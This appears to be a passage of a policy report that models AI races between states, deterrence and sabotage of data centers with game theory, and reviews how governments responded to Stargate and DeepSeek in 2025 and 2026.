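None of the race models described so far lets a rival attack the investment. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a state may use force to prevent a shift in power, but set that case aside to study the dangers of the technology itself. Abraham and colleagues say that c might include conflict between great powers, but such a conflict is then a loss that both countries share, and it never stops either country's program. A lagging state in these models can speed up, cut corners or accept defeat, but it cannot use its remaining strength to stop its rival.

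*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also published by RAND, includes attacks in a game between the United States and China. The first version is a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other because the payoffs are ranked so that each does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and powerful new weapons that might come from AGI, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or its spread to more countries.

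Debs and Monteiro found that the threat of an attack can also keep the peace. Adding the option to attack to Abraham and colleagues' game shows how. With the earlier numbers and c at 1, both countries accelerate if neither can attack. Suppose instead that a country can attack when it sees its rival accelerating, and that a war would leave each with 4. A country that held back while its rival accelerated would get only 3.4 without attacking, so it would attack. The rival would then get 4, rather than the 6.6 it hoped for or the 6 it would have had if both had held back.

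Mutual restraint is then stable if each country has at least a 23 percent chance of detecting its rival's acceleration in time. This threshold is low because a country that accelerates alone gains only 0.6 if it succeeds and loses 2 if its rival attacks. But the threat of attack does not guarantee restraint. If both countries expect a race, each gets 5 by accelerating, which is still better than war, so neither attacks. The option of attack therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game with two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what the countries expect.

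A model without attacks can therefore predict a race where the threat of force would have prevented one. It also cannot predict a war that starts because one side misjudges the other's willingness to fight. Leaving out attacks matters less when war would be ruinous. If a war left each country in this example with less than 3.4, neither would attack to stop the other, and the prediction of a race would still hold. A full-scale war between two nuclear-armed states could easily be that bad. Sabotaging a data center might harm the attacker much less, so a threat of sabotage could be credible where a threat of war was not.

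## 2025: how states reacted to Stargate and DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a surprisingly cheap AI model that performed about as well as the best American model of its kind on sale. The next day President Trump announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers for OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. Both events were public, and each suggested that a rival might soon be stronger, so governments' reactions are a test of the models of proliferation and preventive war. The test is rough, partly because the events came so close together that it is often unclear which one a government was reacting to.

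### What Stargate's backers promised

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and would start deploying $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the American software and cloud company Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX. OpenAI said the project would help protect the national security of the United States and its allies. It also said the partners were still finalizing their agreements.

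The backers had reasons to make the plan sound large. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) noted that OpenAI chose to announce Stargate on the second day of the new administration, when political publicity was at its height. According to Data Center Dynamics, the investors said at the launch that the project was possible only because of Trump. Elon Musk, who then worked in the White House and competed with OpenAI, claimed that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied this.

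The most concrete part of the plan was a site at Abilene, Texas, where workers had begun clearing land in May 2024, almost eight months before the announcement. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* relays a report that the joint company had hired no staff and was developing no data centers more than a year after the launch. OpenAI tried to build its own data centers, but lenders would not finance them. OpenAI then went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each.

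### How much of it exists

By 10 September 2026 Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, with 618 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates in its database entry *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that the last two opened around 1 November. That would bring the site to 824 megawatts and its cost to $31.2 billion. That date may be slightly early, because Oracle still called the campus "nearly complete" on 20 November, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*.

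Twenty-two months into Stargate's 48-month plan, the finished part had cost about 6 percent of the promised $500 billion, by Epoch AI's figure. This excludes the partners' spending on unfinished sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found that six other sites in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio were under construction in April, and none was running. All seven sites together should have more than 9 gigawatts of capacity by 2029. By April, OpenAI had already dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft had taken on the adjacent site.

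Progress since then has been uneven. In November, Texas gave the site in Shackelford County a permit for a 2,582-megawatt gas plant, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, and Oracle expected to hand over the first racks of new Nvidia chips there within weeks. In New Mexico, Oracle warned the developers that power and permit problems might delay the project, the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức reported in *Siêu dự án AI Stargate 500 tỷ USD mắc kẹt*. But in August 2026, OpenAI leased a single campus with about as much planned capacity as the first seven sites combined, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026).

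A foreign government could follow most of this from space because, as Epoch AI points out, the cooling equipment of a large data center is very hard to hide. Satellites are less useful for telling when the chips inside start to work. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that four buildings at Abilene were running. It later moved the date for two of them to May, after Oracle said that only 200 megawatts were in operation. A rival watching Stargate would have known the location and planned size of the buildings, but it could easily have been wrong by months about when they would add to American capability.

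### What DeepSeek spent

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) compares R1's performance to that of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had released in late December 2024, and let anyone download and use R1.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. On 27 January, investors reacted to the news by selling technology shares. Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company on Wall Street, and the Nasdaq index fell 3.1 percent, according to StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption*. Fortune (2025) reported that shares in the chip designer Broadcom fell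 more than 19 percent and shares in TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, fell more than 15 percent.

The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 excluded earlier research and trial runs, so it understates the cost of becoming able to build the model. SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm that studies the chip industry, called the figure wrong and estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. In September 2025 DeepSeek revealed that the step from V3 to R1 had cost $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. That figure excludes the cost of V3 itself, which outside estimates put at tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

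The reported size of the final training run is believable, however. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that a model like V3 should need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. The run was still small for a model this capable. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with a Meta model that used 11 times as many chip-hours (30.84 million), on better chips, and performed no better.

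In the models, a cheaper investment is harder to deter. In Debs and Monteiro's two-period example, the deterrer must detect 86 percent of investments if each costs 0.05, and 98.6 percent if each costs a tenth of that. A small training run is also harder to detect. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, and by September 2026 Abilene had roughly 370 times as much computing power (counting an H800 as equal to an H100, the unit Epoch AI uses). But a state could not have copied DeepSeek for $5.6 million, because it would first have had to pay for the chips, staff and failed experiments. The cost probably fell much less than investors feared.

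### China

China probably planned some of its early 2025 AI spending before Trump announced Stargate. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) was registered on 17 January 2025, four days before the announcement. Within days of the announcement, the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) in financing for the AI industry over five years. The timing suggests a response to Stargate, but a bank is unlikely to plan a program of that size in less than a week.

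On 6 March the head of China's main planning agency announced a state venture fund for AI, quantum technology, hydrogen energy and other fields. The government expected it to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan from local governments and private investors over 20 years, and launched it that December. Spread evenly, that is about $7 billion a year across all these fields, compared with the $125 billion a year that Stargate promised for AI alone.

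At a Politburo study session on AI on 25 April, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's top leaders that China should become self-reliant in AI, including in advanced chips and basic software, and should put the technology to practical use. In August the State Council, China's cabinet, published detailed plans for "AI Plus," a program to spread AI through industry, science and public services. The target is for more than 70 percent of key sectors to use new AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The government had already named the program in its March 2024 work report, so neither Stargate nor R1 can have inspired it, although R1's success probably made it easier to carry out.

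China also tried to shape the international rules on AI. At an annual conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for global AI governance and proposed an international organization for AI cooperation. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The United States had published its own plan three days earlier, but because the conference takes place every year, the timing is weak evidence that China's plan was a response.

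Chinese officials did not present any of these measures as a reply to American spending, though they do not usually name a rival's program as the reason for their own. The emphasis on chips makes sense as a response to American export controls, which were already more than two years old.

### Europe and India

France made the most explicit comparison with Stargate. On 9 February 2025, the day before an AI summit opened in Paris, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment and called it France's equivalent of Stargate. The promised sums were similar per person, at about €1,600 for each inhabitant of France and about $1,500 for each American. Most of the French money was to come from private and foreign investors, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates, whose fund MGX was also a shareholder in Stargate.

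Two days later Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI, which aims to mobilize €200 billion. Companies and investors had separately pledged €150 billion of this. The plan includes €20 billion for "gigafactories," data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Von der Leyen said that the AI race was far from over and that global leadership was still open. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 nonbinding proposals for gigafactories.

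The summit had given European leaders an occasion and a deadline for announcing investments long before Stargate was announced. Investors must have been discussing some of the French projects for months. Stargate probably affected how Macron described the total more than what the investors decided to build.

In India, by contrast, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, cited DeepSeek's low costs to defend the size of the country's AI program, for which the cabinet had approved about $1.2 billion in 2024. On 30 January he announced that India would build its own large model.

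### Britain and the Gulf

Britain published its AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, a week before either event. The plan called for a twentyfold increase in publicly controlled computing power by 2030 and for zones where developers could build data centers faster. After Stargate, the government relied heavily on American companies. During Trump's state visit in September, Britain and the United States signed a technology agreement, and American companies promised £31 billion of investment. OpenAI announced a British branch of Stargate the same week. The United States reportedly suspended the agreement in December during a trade dispute, which illustrates the weakness of depending on the leading state.

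The Gulf states joined the American buildout more directly. When Trump visited the region in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A 1-gigawatt part, Stargate UAE, would serve OpenAI, and the Emirates agreed to invest in similar projects in the United States. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company called Humain, which ordered 18,000 advanced Nvidia chips as a first step. In November the United States authorized the export of up to 35,000 advanced chips each to Humain and G42, the Emirati company building the Abu Dhabi campus.

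### The American reply to DeepSeek

On 27 January, as the markets fell, Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. He said cheaper methods could be good for the United States because its companies could get the same results for less. His administration thus treated the model as a commercial challenge from the first day, although American agencies soon began to keep it off their devices for security reasons.

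The government's main strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, followed on 23 July. It describes a race for global dominance in AI and recommends more than 90 measures, including faster permits for data centers, support for models that anyone can download, exports of complete American AI systems to allies, and stricter enforcement of chip controls. The support for open models may owe something to DeepSeek, whose free model had spread quickly around the world. But Trump had ordered such a plan on 23 January, before the market fall, so the plan as a whole was not a reaction to it.

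In November 2025 Trump signed an order for the Genesis Mission, which combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to speed up research using AI. The order compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, which was natural because the laboratories also design nuclear weapons. But most of the order concerned scientific discovery and energy, and it set no budget close to Stargate's.

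### Five kinds of response

A government that sees a rival invest can match the investment, copy what works at lower cost, join the leader, restrict the rival's inputs, or threaten force. The first four occurred in 2025.

| Government | Measure | Sum or scale | Stated link to a rival | Main kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Investment pledges, 9 February | €109 billion | Compared by Macron to Stargate | Matching |
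| European Union | InvestAI, 11 February | €200 billion | General talk of a race | Matching |
| China | Venture fund, 6 March | Nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years | None | Weak matching |
| China | AI Plus, 26 August | No overall budget | None | Following cheaply |
| India | National model, 30 January | About $1.2 billion, approved in 2024 | DeepSeek's low costs | Following cheaply |
| UAE | Stargate UAE, 22 May | 1 gigawatt | Partner of the leader | Joining |
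| Saudi Arabia | Humain, 12 May | 18,000 chips at first | Partner of the leader | Joining |
| Britain | Technology agreement, 18 September | £31 billion from American companies | Partner of the leader | Joining |
| United States | AI Action Plan, 23 July | No overall budget | Race for dominance | Matching and restricting |

The sums are not comparable because some are public money, some are private pledges, and some include projects that companies would have built anyway.

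The United States and China both restricted exports of inputs to AI. The United States began requiring licenses in April 2025 to export even the weaker chips Nvidia had designed for China, then let sales resume in July. In October China announced controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers need, with case-by-case review for uses that included military AI. In November, after Trump and Xi met, it suspended the controls for a year. Several governments also restricted DeepSeek's app. Italy blocked it over data protection, and Australia banned it from government devices. Such measures limit a company's customers but do not stop it from training a better model.

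In 2025, no government appears to have publicly threatened force in response to Stargate or R1, though some American writers began to discuss sabotaging data centers.

### What rivals may have believed

No theory predicts that Britain, France, the Gulf states or India would have attacked Stargate's site in Texas, so their responses cannot test a model of preventive war. They show only how much these states wanted AI or feared depending on others for it. That leaves two cases involving rivals, China's reaction to Stargate and the United States' reaction to DeepSeek.

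China may have thought that Stargate would shift power only slightly. In the two-period example, where the cost of war is 0.2, the deterrer accepts any shift of 0.22 or less. China may also have doubted that the money existed. If the full project would shift power by 0.4 but might never happen, the deterrer should attack only if it thinks the chance of completion is above 56 percent. Stargate's backers had strong reasons to exaggerate their spending. States that want a bomb try to hide theirs, so a weapons program rarely raises this doubt.

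Or China may have expected a large shift and seen no way to stop it. A war with the United States could leave China with nothing. If the deterrer's war payoff in the example is zero, the cost of war is 0.8, and preventing even a shift that gave the target the whole good would be worth only 0.72, less than that cost. China would have kept the peace in either case, so the absence of threats is almost no evidence of how large a shift it expected.

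China's modest public spending does not settle the question either. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. A government that cannot get enough chips to fill new data centers gains little from promising hundreds of billions to build them. It would do better to fund chipmaking and get more use out of existing models, which is roughly what Xi asked for in April.

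In contest models, a state whose rival spends more should sometimes raise its own spending and sometimes cut it. In the simplest contest, with a prize worth 100, a state's best reply to a rival that spends 25 is to spend 25 as well. If the rival doubles its spending to 50, the best reply falls to about 21, because each extra dollar now adds less to the state's chance of winning. If the rival spends 100, the best reply is to spend nothing. But if a weak rival raises its spending from 4 to 9, the leader should raise its own from 16 to 21.

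By this reasoning, a state that was behind should not have tried to match Stargate, and the United States should have worked harder once DeepSeek narrowed the gap. This fits the behavior of China and the United States fairly well. Investors briefly bet that cheap models would instead reduce demand for chips, but OpenAI kept adding sites. France does not fit, unless Stargate convinced it that the prize was larger than it had thought. If the prize were worth 200, the best reply to a rival's 50 would be 50. A simpler explanation is that the French pledges came mostly from investors who expected to earn the money back from customers.

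The remaining possibility is that neither government regarded the other's investment as a weapon. The best evidence for this is that sales continued. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a much stronger chip than those it had designed for China, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the United States. A state that feared a rival's enrichment plant would not sell that rival better centrifuges for a share of the revenue. Washington did keep chip controls on what it thought would matter most to Chinese power, which shows that it saw some military danger, so its view was probably mixed.

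Governments also want others to see their public measures. If China stepped up its spying on American laboratories after Stargate, or if either country prepared to disable the other's data centers in a crisis, it would have kept this secret. Such actions would look very different from the speeches and investment funds of 2025, and a state would take them if it thought the shift in power was large, could not stop it openly, and still wanted to prevent it.

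## 2025 and 2026: would a rival attack an AI buildout?

Soon after the Stargate announcement, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world through AI, and that fear of sabotage could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. They called the standoff they expected "mutual assured AI malfunction," or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

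### A prediction and a recommendation

A state that built a superintelligence and kept control of it could overpower its rivals, and a state that lost control of one could endanger everybody. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act against either threat. Rivals could spy on the state's AI project, sabotage it secretly, attack it openly through computer networks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary because the quieter methods are relatively easy. Any rival that felt threatened could act alone, so the state building the AI would have to reassure all of them.

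Hendrycks and colleagues say this prediction already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To make the standoff more stable, they recommend that governments agree on how serious each kind of attack is, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They also recommend that governments agree not to fortify their data centers. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will eventually give way to slow development of superintelligence under international supervision.

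They deny advocating attacks, and compare themselves to the analysts who described nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war. But they also advise states to get better at disabling AI projects through cyberattacks, which goes well beyond description. A reader could accept their prediction and still think this advice would make the world more dangerous.

MAIM corresponds to the peaceful outcome in Debs and Monteiro's model, in which T wants a new capability but doesn't invest because D would attack if it saw the investment. MAIM is "mutual" because each country is both a target and a deterrer. If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out, so the lack of attacks on data centers does not count against the theory.

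However, the same equilibrium requires T to hold back, and the United States has kept building data centers. No government publicly threatened force over Stargate or DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. So far this looks more like the outcome in which T builds and D accepts it. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that the threat applies only to a bid for superintelligence, not to data centers that serve ordinary customers. That answer is consistent, but then nobody can test the prediction until a state makes such a bid.

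### Why a rival might carry out the threat

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already drawn a similar conclusion from the arguments of people who want the United States to race. Those people assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman reply that if both assumptions hold, a rival should see an American project as a threat to its survival and have good reason to attack before it succeeds.

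They allow three exceptions. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but this contradicts the argument for racing. The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or the rival might think it could win the race itself, in which case the race is close and the United States might lose it.

This is a strong argument against racing for a decisive advantage, because the advantage that makes the race seem worth winning also gives rivals a reason to stop it. The argument does not show that superintelligence would provide such an advantage. Anyone who doubts that it would can reject both the case for racing and the prediction of an attack.

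In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney tests the prediction by dividing it into three claims. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader and China as the potential attacker, though he notes that Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence.
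2. If it expects this, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months.
3. The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war.

The best support for the second claim is the commitment problem that Fearon described in 1995. The United States could promise to leave China's government alone, but once it had a decisive advantage, no outside pressure could make it keep that promise. Delaney considers whether AI could enforce the promise. The United States might design its systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block anyone from building a replacement without that safeguard. He suspects that Washington would be unwilling to accept such a strict limit. He also notes that even a dominant United States might leave China alone, because its losses from a confrontation could exceed its gains.

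For the third claim, Delaney argues that American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. A China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for the United States to agree to a slowdown. But American leaders might see any concession as weakness.

Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 percent and each of the others about 60 percent, assuming the earlier claims hold. Multiplying them gives about 25 percent. These are one researcher's judgments, but they show how several plausible steps can combine into an unlikely outcome. The figure may understate deterrence, because the second claim counts only delays that China causes by acting and leaves out cases where the leader slows down before anyone attacks, which is when deterrence works best.

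### How the target's nuclear weapons change the calculation

In the baseline example, D's war payoff was 0.6, which is unrealistically high for a war against a nuclear-armed state. Suppose it falls to 0.3 because T can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The cost of war, C, then rises from 0.2 to 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. D would still lose only 0.36 by letting T build, which is less than the cost of war, so D no longer prefers war. T knows this and can invest openly.

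A larger shift could make the threat credible again. D will fight only if Δ is greater than C ÷ 0.9.

| D's war payoff, w_D(0) | Cost of war, C | Smallest shift D would fight to stop | T's war payoff after that shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.8 | none | none |

When C is 0.5, D accepts a shift that would let T win most disputes, but would fight to stop one that gave T nearly everything. The threat of open war between nuclear powers therefore depends on AI providing something close to a decisive advantage. If war would leave D with nothing, D would not fight even to prevent that.

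These thresholds depend on how long the damage lasts. In Debs and Monteiro's repeated game, war hurts D only in the period when it attacks, and D would fight over the baseline shift even with C at 0.5. In Powell's version, the damage continues in every later period, and D would fight only if T's payoff rose above 0.78. Powell's assumption is more realistic for a nuclear war because destroyed cities would take decades to rebuild.

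The danger of losing control of AI could also restore D's threat to attack. Suppose T's project has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in the second period, in which each state would lose 4, four times the value of the disputed good. This adds 0.18 to what D loses by waiting, bringing the total to 0.54, just enough to justify a war that costs 0.5. The same danger makes the project less attractive to T, so D would have to detect only 72 percent of investments to deter it, instead of 86 percent. But if T thinks its AI is safe, it is no easier to deter, even though D is more willing to attack.

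### How the deterrer's nuclear weapons shrink the shift

China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so either would be attacking a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that AI is unlikely to make these weapons useless. If he is right, Δ is much smaller than advocates and critics of an AI race usually assume.

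Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 percent as many people as the United States. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country like that could not have resisted a determined great power without a strong ally. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival or force it to give up something vital.

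A state could escape this limit only by destroying all its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or by blocking nearly all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might make both possible by finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers or by greatly improving missile defense. Fearon doubts it, because a disarming attack would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right the first time, with no realistic test beforehand. A hypothetical attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 hidden launchers would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. The defender could also add decoys, randomize its movements, and find ways to deliver nuclear weapons without missiles.

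Fearon does expect AI to matter in conventional war. It might help a state seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or seize land that a nuclear power does not consider vital. He mentions that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Δ may therefore be large in a dispute over Taiwan and small when a government's survival is at stake. If AI would raise T's war payoff only from 0.2 to 0.3, D would lose 0.09 by accepting that increase, and would not fight even if war cost only 0.2.

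Tan's model of a race to deploy AGI would also change if nuclear retaliation remained possible. Tan contrasts that race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that attacks first wins a prize if it disarms its rival and suffers retaliation if it fails. Suppose an attack has an even chance of success and lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 either way. To justify attacking, the prize must be worth more than 12 if retaliation would lower the payoff by another 10, and more than 102 if it would lower it by another 100. Worse retaliation therefore makes the attacker more cautious, whereas in Tan's earlier AGI example states raced for any prize worth more than 2, however terrible a catastrophe would be. Tan assumes that the winner of the AGI race will dominate its rival completely and need not fear retaliation. If Fearon is right, the loser could still destroy some of the winner's cities, so the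 winner could not safely take the whole prize.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that Fearon gives too little weight to superintelligence because it is hard to imagine, when something hard to imagine can still be likely. They suggest that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The objection is fair against anyone who claims to know that nuclear deterrence will survive. But it doesn't help D estimate Δ either, and Fearon's point about testing still applies, because even with a very capable AI, a leader would have to risk the country on an untried plan.

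### Attacks that cost less than war

The strongest reply to Fearon is that D need not start a war. Let q be the chance that sabotage stops T's program, a its direct cost to D, r the chance that it leads to war, and L what that war would cost D. D prefers sabotage to doing nothing if

qδΔ > a + rL.

With the baseline shift, sabotage that works half the time is worth 0.18 to D. If carrying it out lowers D's payoff by 0.02 and a war would lower it by a further 0.5, D will accept up to a 32 percent chance that the sabotage leads to war. If the war would lower D's payoff by ten times as much, D will still accept up to about a 3 percent chance. Nuclear weapons on both sides can therefore deter D from choosing open war without deterring it from sabotage. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that an attacker might expect a limited strike to stay limited, because neither side would want a nuclear war.

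But a credible threat of attack may not deter a rival if the attack is too likely to fail. In the baseline example, investing is worthwhile for T if its program has even a 14 percent chance of success. If D sees everything but can sabotage the program only once, and the sabotage has a 50 percent chance of working, T will invest and D will attack. The result is repeated covert conflict rather than the stable standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

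D could try more than once. Three independent attempts would cut T's chance to 12.5 percent, just low enough to deter it. Commercial revenue makes deterrence harder, as it did for detection. If customers repaid 80 percent of the investment whatever happened, D would need six attempts. Each attempt would also carry its own risk of war, and T could learn from each one how to protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues compare secret sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Stuxnet did this without causing a war, but Iran went on to enrich uranium to 60 percent.

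RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and that a government would have no obvious threshold for deciding when to attack. Delaney answers that computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places. He also thinks a vague threat can deter, and gives the example of Russia, which may be more careful with its aircraft near NATO countries because it does not know exactly when they would shoot one down.

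The lack of a threshold is a bigger problem for MAIM than this answer implies. If T divides a shift of 0.4 into ten equal steps, stopping any one of them is worth only 0.036 to D. D can weigh all the remaining steps together, but then it has to attack to prevent steps that T may not take for years.

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, warns in the RAND collection that a state will be hard to deter if it thinks it can hide its part in an attack. Secrecy also weakens the attacker's message, because if T's engineers think an ordinary fault ruined their work, T will fix it and carry on. To be deterred, T doesn't need to know who attacked, but it has to realize that someone is likely to attack again. Delaney suggests that China could show it was serious by starting with small attacks and gradually making them worse. This would make the threat clearer, but China would lose much of the deniability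 that made small attacks low-risk.

### Whether to stay vulnerable

These problems explain a disagreement about how to build data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to remain vulnerable so that the threat stays credible. They estimate that building the largest ones deep underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the work before it was complete. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient. Its stated aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, not to win the race or slow it down.

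Resilience lowers q in the condition for sabotage. If q fell from 0.5 to 0.1, sabotage would be worth 0.036 to D, which would then accept at most a 3 percent chance of the less costly war. D would attack less, but T could also invest more freely. Resilience is therefore a better policy than vulnerability only for someone who fears an attack more than a reckless bid for superintelligence.

The change from vulnerable to resilient could itself be dangerous, because a rival that expected to lose its chance to attack would have a reason to do so early, as Israel did at Osirak and al-Kibar. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, the standoff would depend entirely on threats to use missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable. Better protection against sabotage could thus leave D to choose between accepting T's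 program and risking war.

Location involves a similar trade-off. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers in remote areas so that an attack would kill fewer people. But Mueller notes that a government can make its threat to retaliate more believable by placing likely targets near civilians. Remote sites therefore make it easier for a rival to decide to attack.

### What leaders believe

Even if Fearon and Hendrycks are both wrong about the technology, governments might act the same way in the next few years. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI will matter more for deterrence than how close anyone is to AGI or what AGI can do. A government that feared a disarming strike could attack to prevent it, even if such a strike were impossible.

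These beliefs matter especially when D can attack without much risk of war. Suppose D thinks AI will either give T a decisive advantage, with a shift of 0.8, or make little difference, with a shift of 0.1. D would start a war that cost 0.5 only if it was about 65 percent sure of the decisive advantage. It would approve the earlier form of sabotage, with a 10 percent chance of causing the same war, if it was only 8 percent sure. A small group of officials who took superintelligence seriously might therefore persuade a skeptical government to approve sabotage long before they could persuade it to go to war.

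Mueller therefore advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. He recognizes that governments have limited influence over such exaggeration, since companies have strong reasons to make large claims to investors. A leading state can also try to signal restraint, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND volume, thinks uncertainty before AGI arrives is more dangerous than AGI itself, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed encourages countries and companies to neglect safety and security. The models support Kreps on the danger of misjudgment, but in them a rapid shift also gives D more reason to attack. Faster development would shorten the period in which mistakes could happen but make each mistake more harmful.

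China may not want to stop American AI. Mueller suggests that it might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy what works and put it to better use. Attacking American laboratories would interrupt the research China hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. If D has an even chance of catching up before T can exploit its lead, D's expected loss from the baseline shift falls from 0.36 to 0.18, so D would not fight even if war cost only 0.2. Delaney replies that copying a model may not be enough, because China has fewer chips to run it on.

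*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) compares three scenarios using factors that make preventive war more or less likely. It concludes that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

The strike condition suggests why. A state that already has AGI may expect to win easily. Suppose it would get 0.75 from a war and its rival 0.2, so C is only 0.05. It would fight to prevent its rival's war payoff from rising by even 0.06. The Maori tribes that attacked before their neighbors could buy muskets may have reasoned this way. But the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, although Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed doing so. A monopoly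 on AGI would make C small only if it also protected its owner from nuclear retaliation, which Fearon thinks unlikely.

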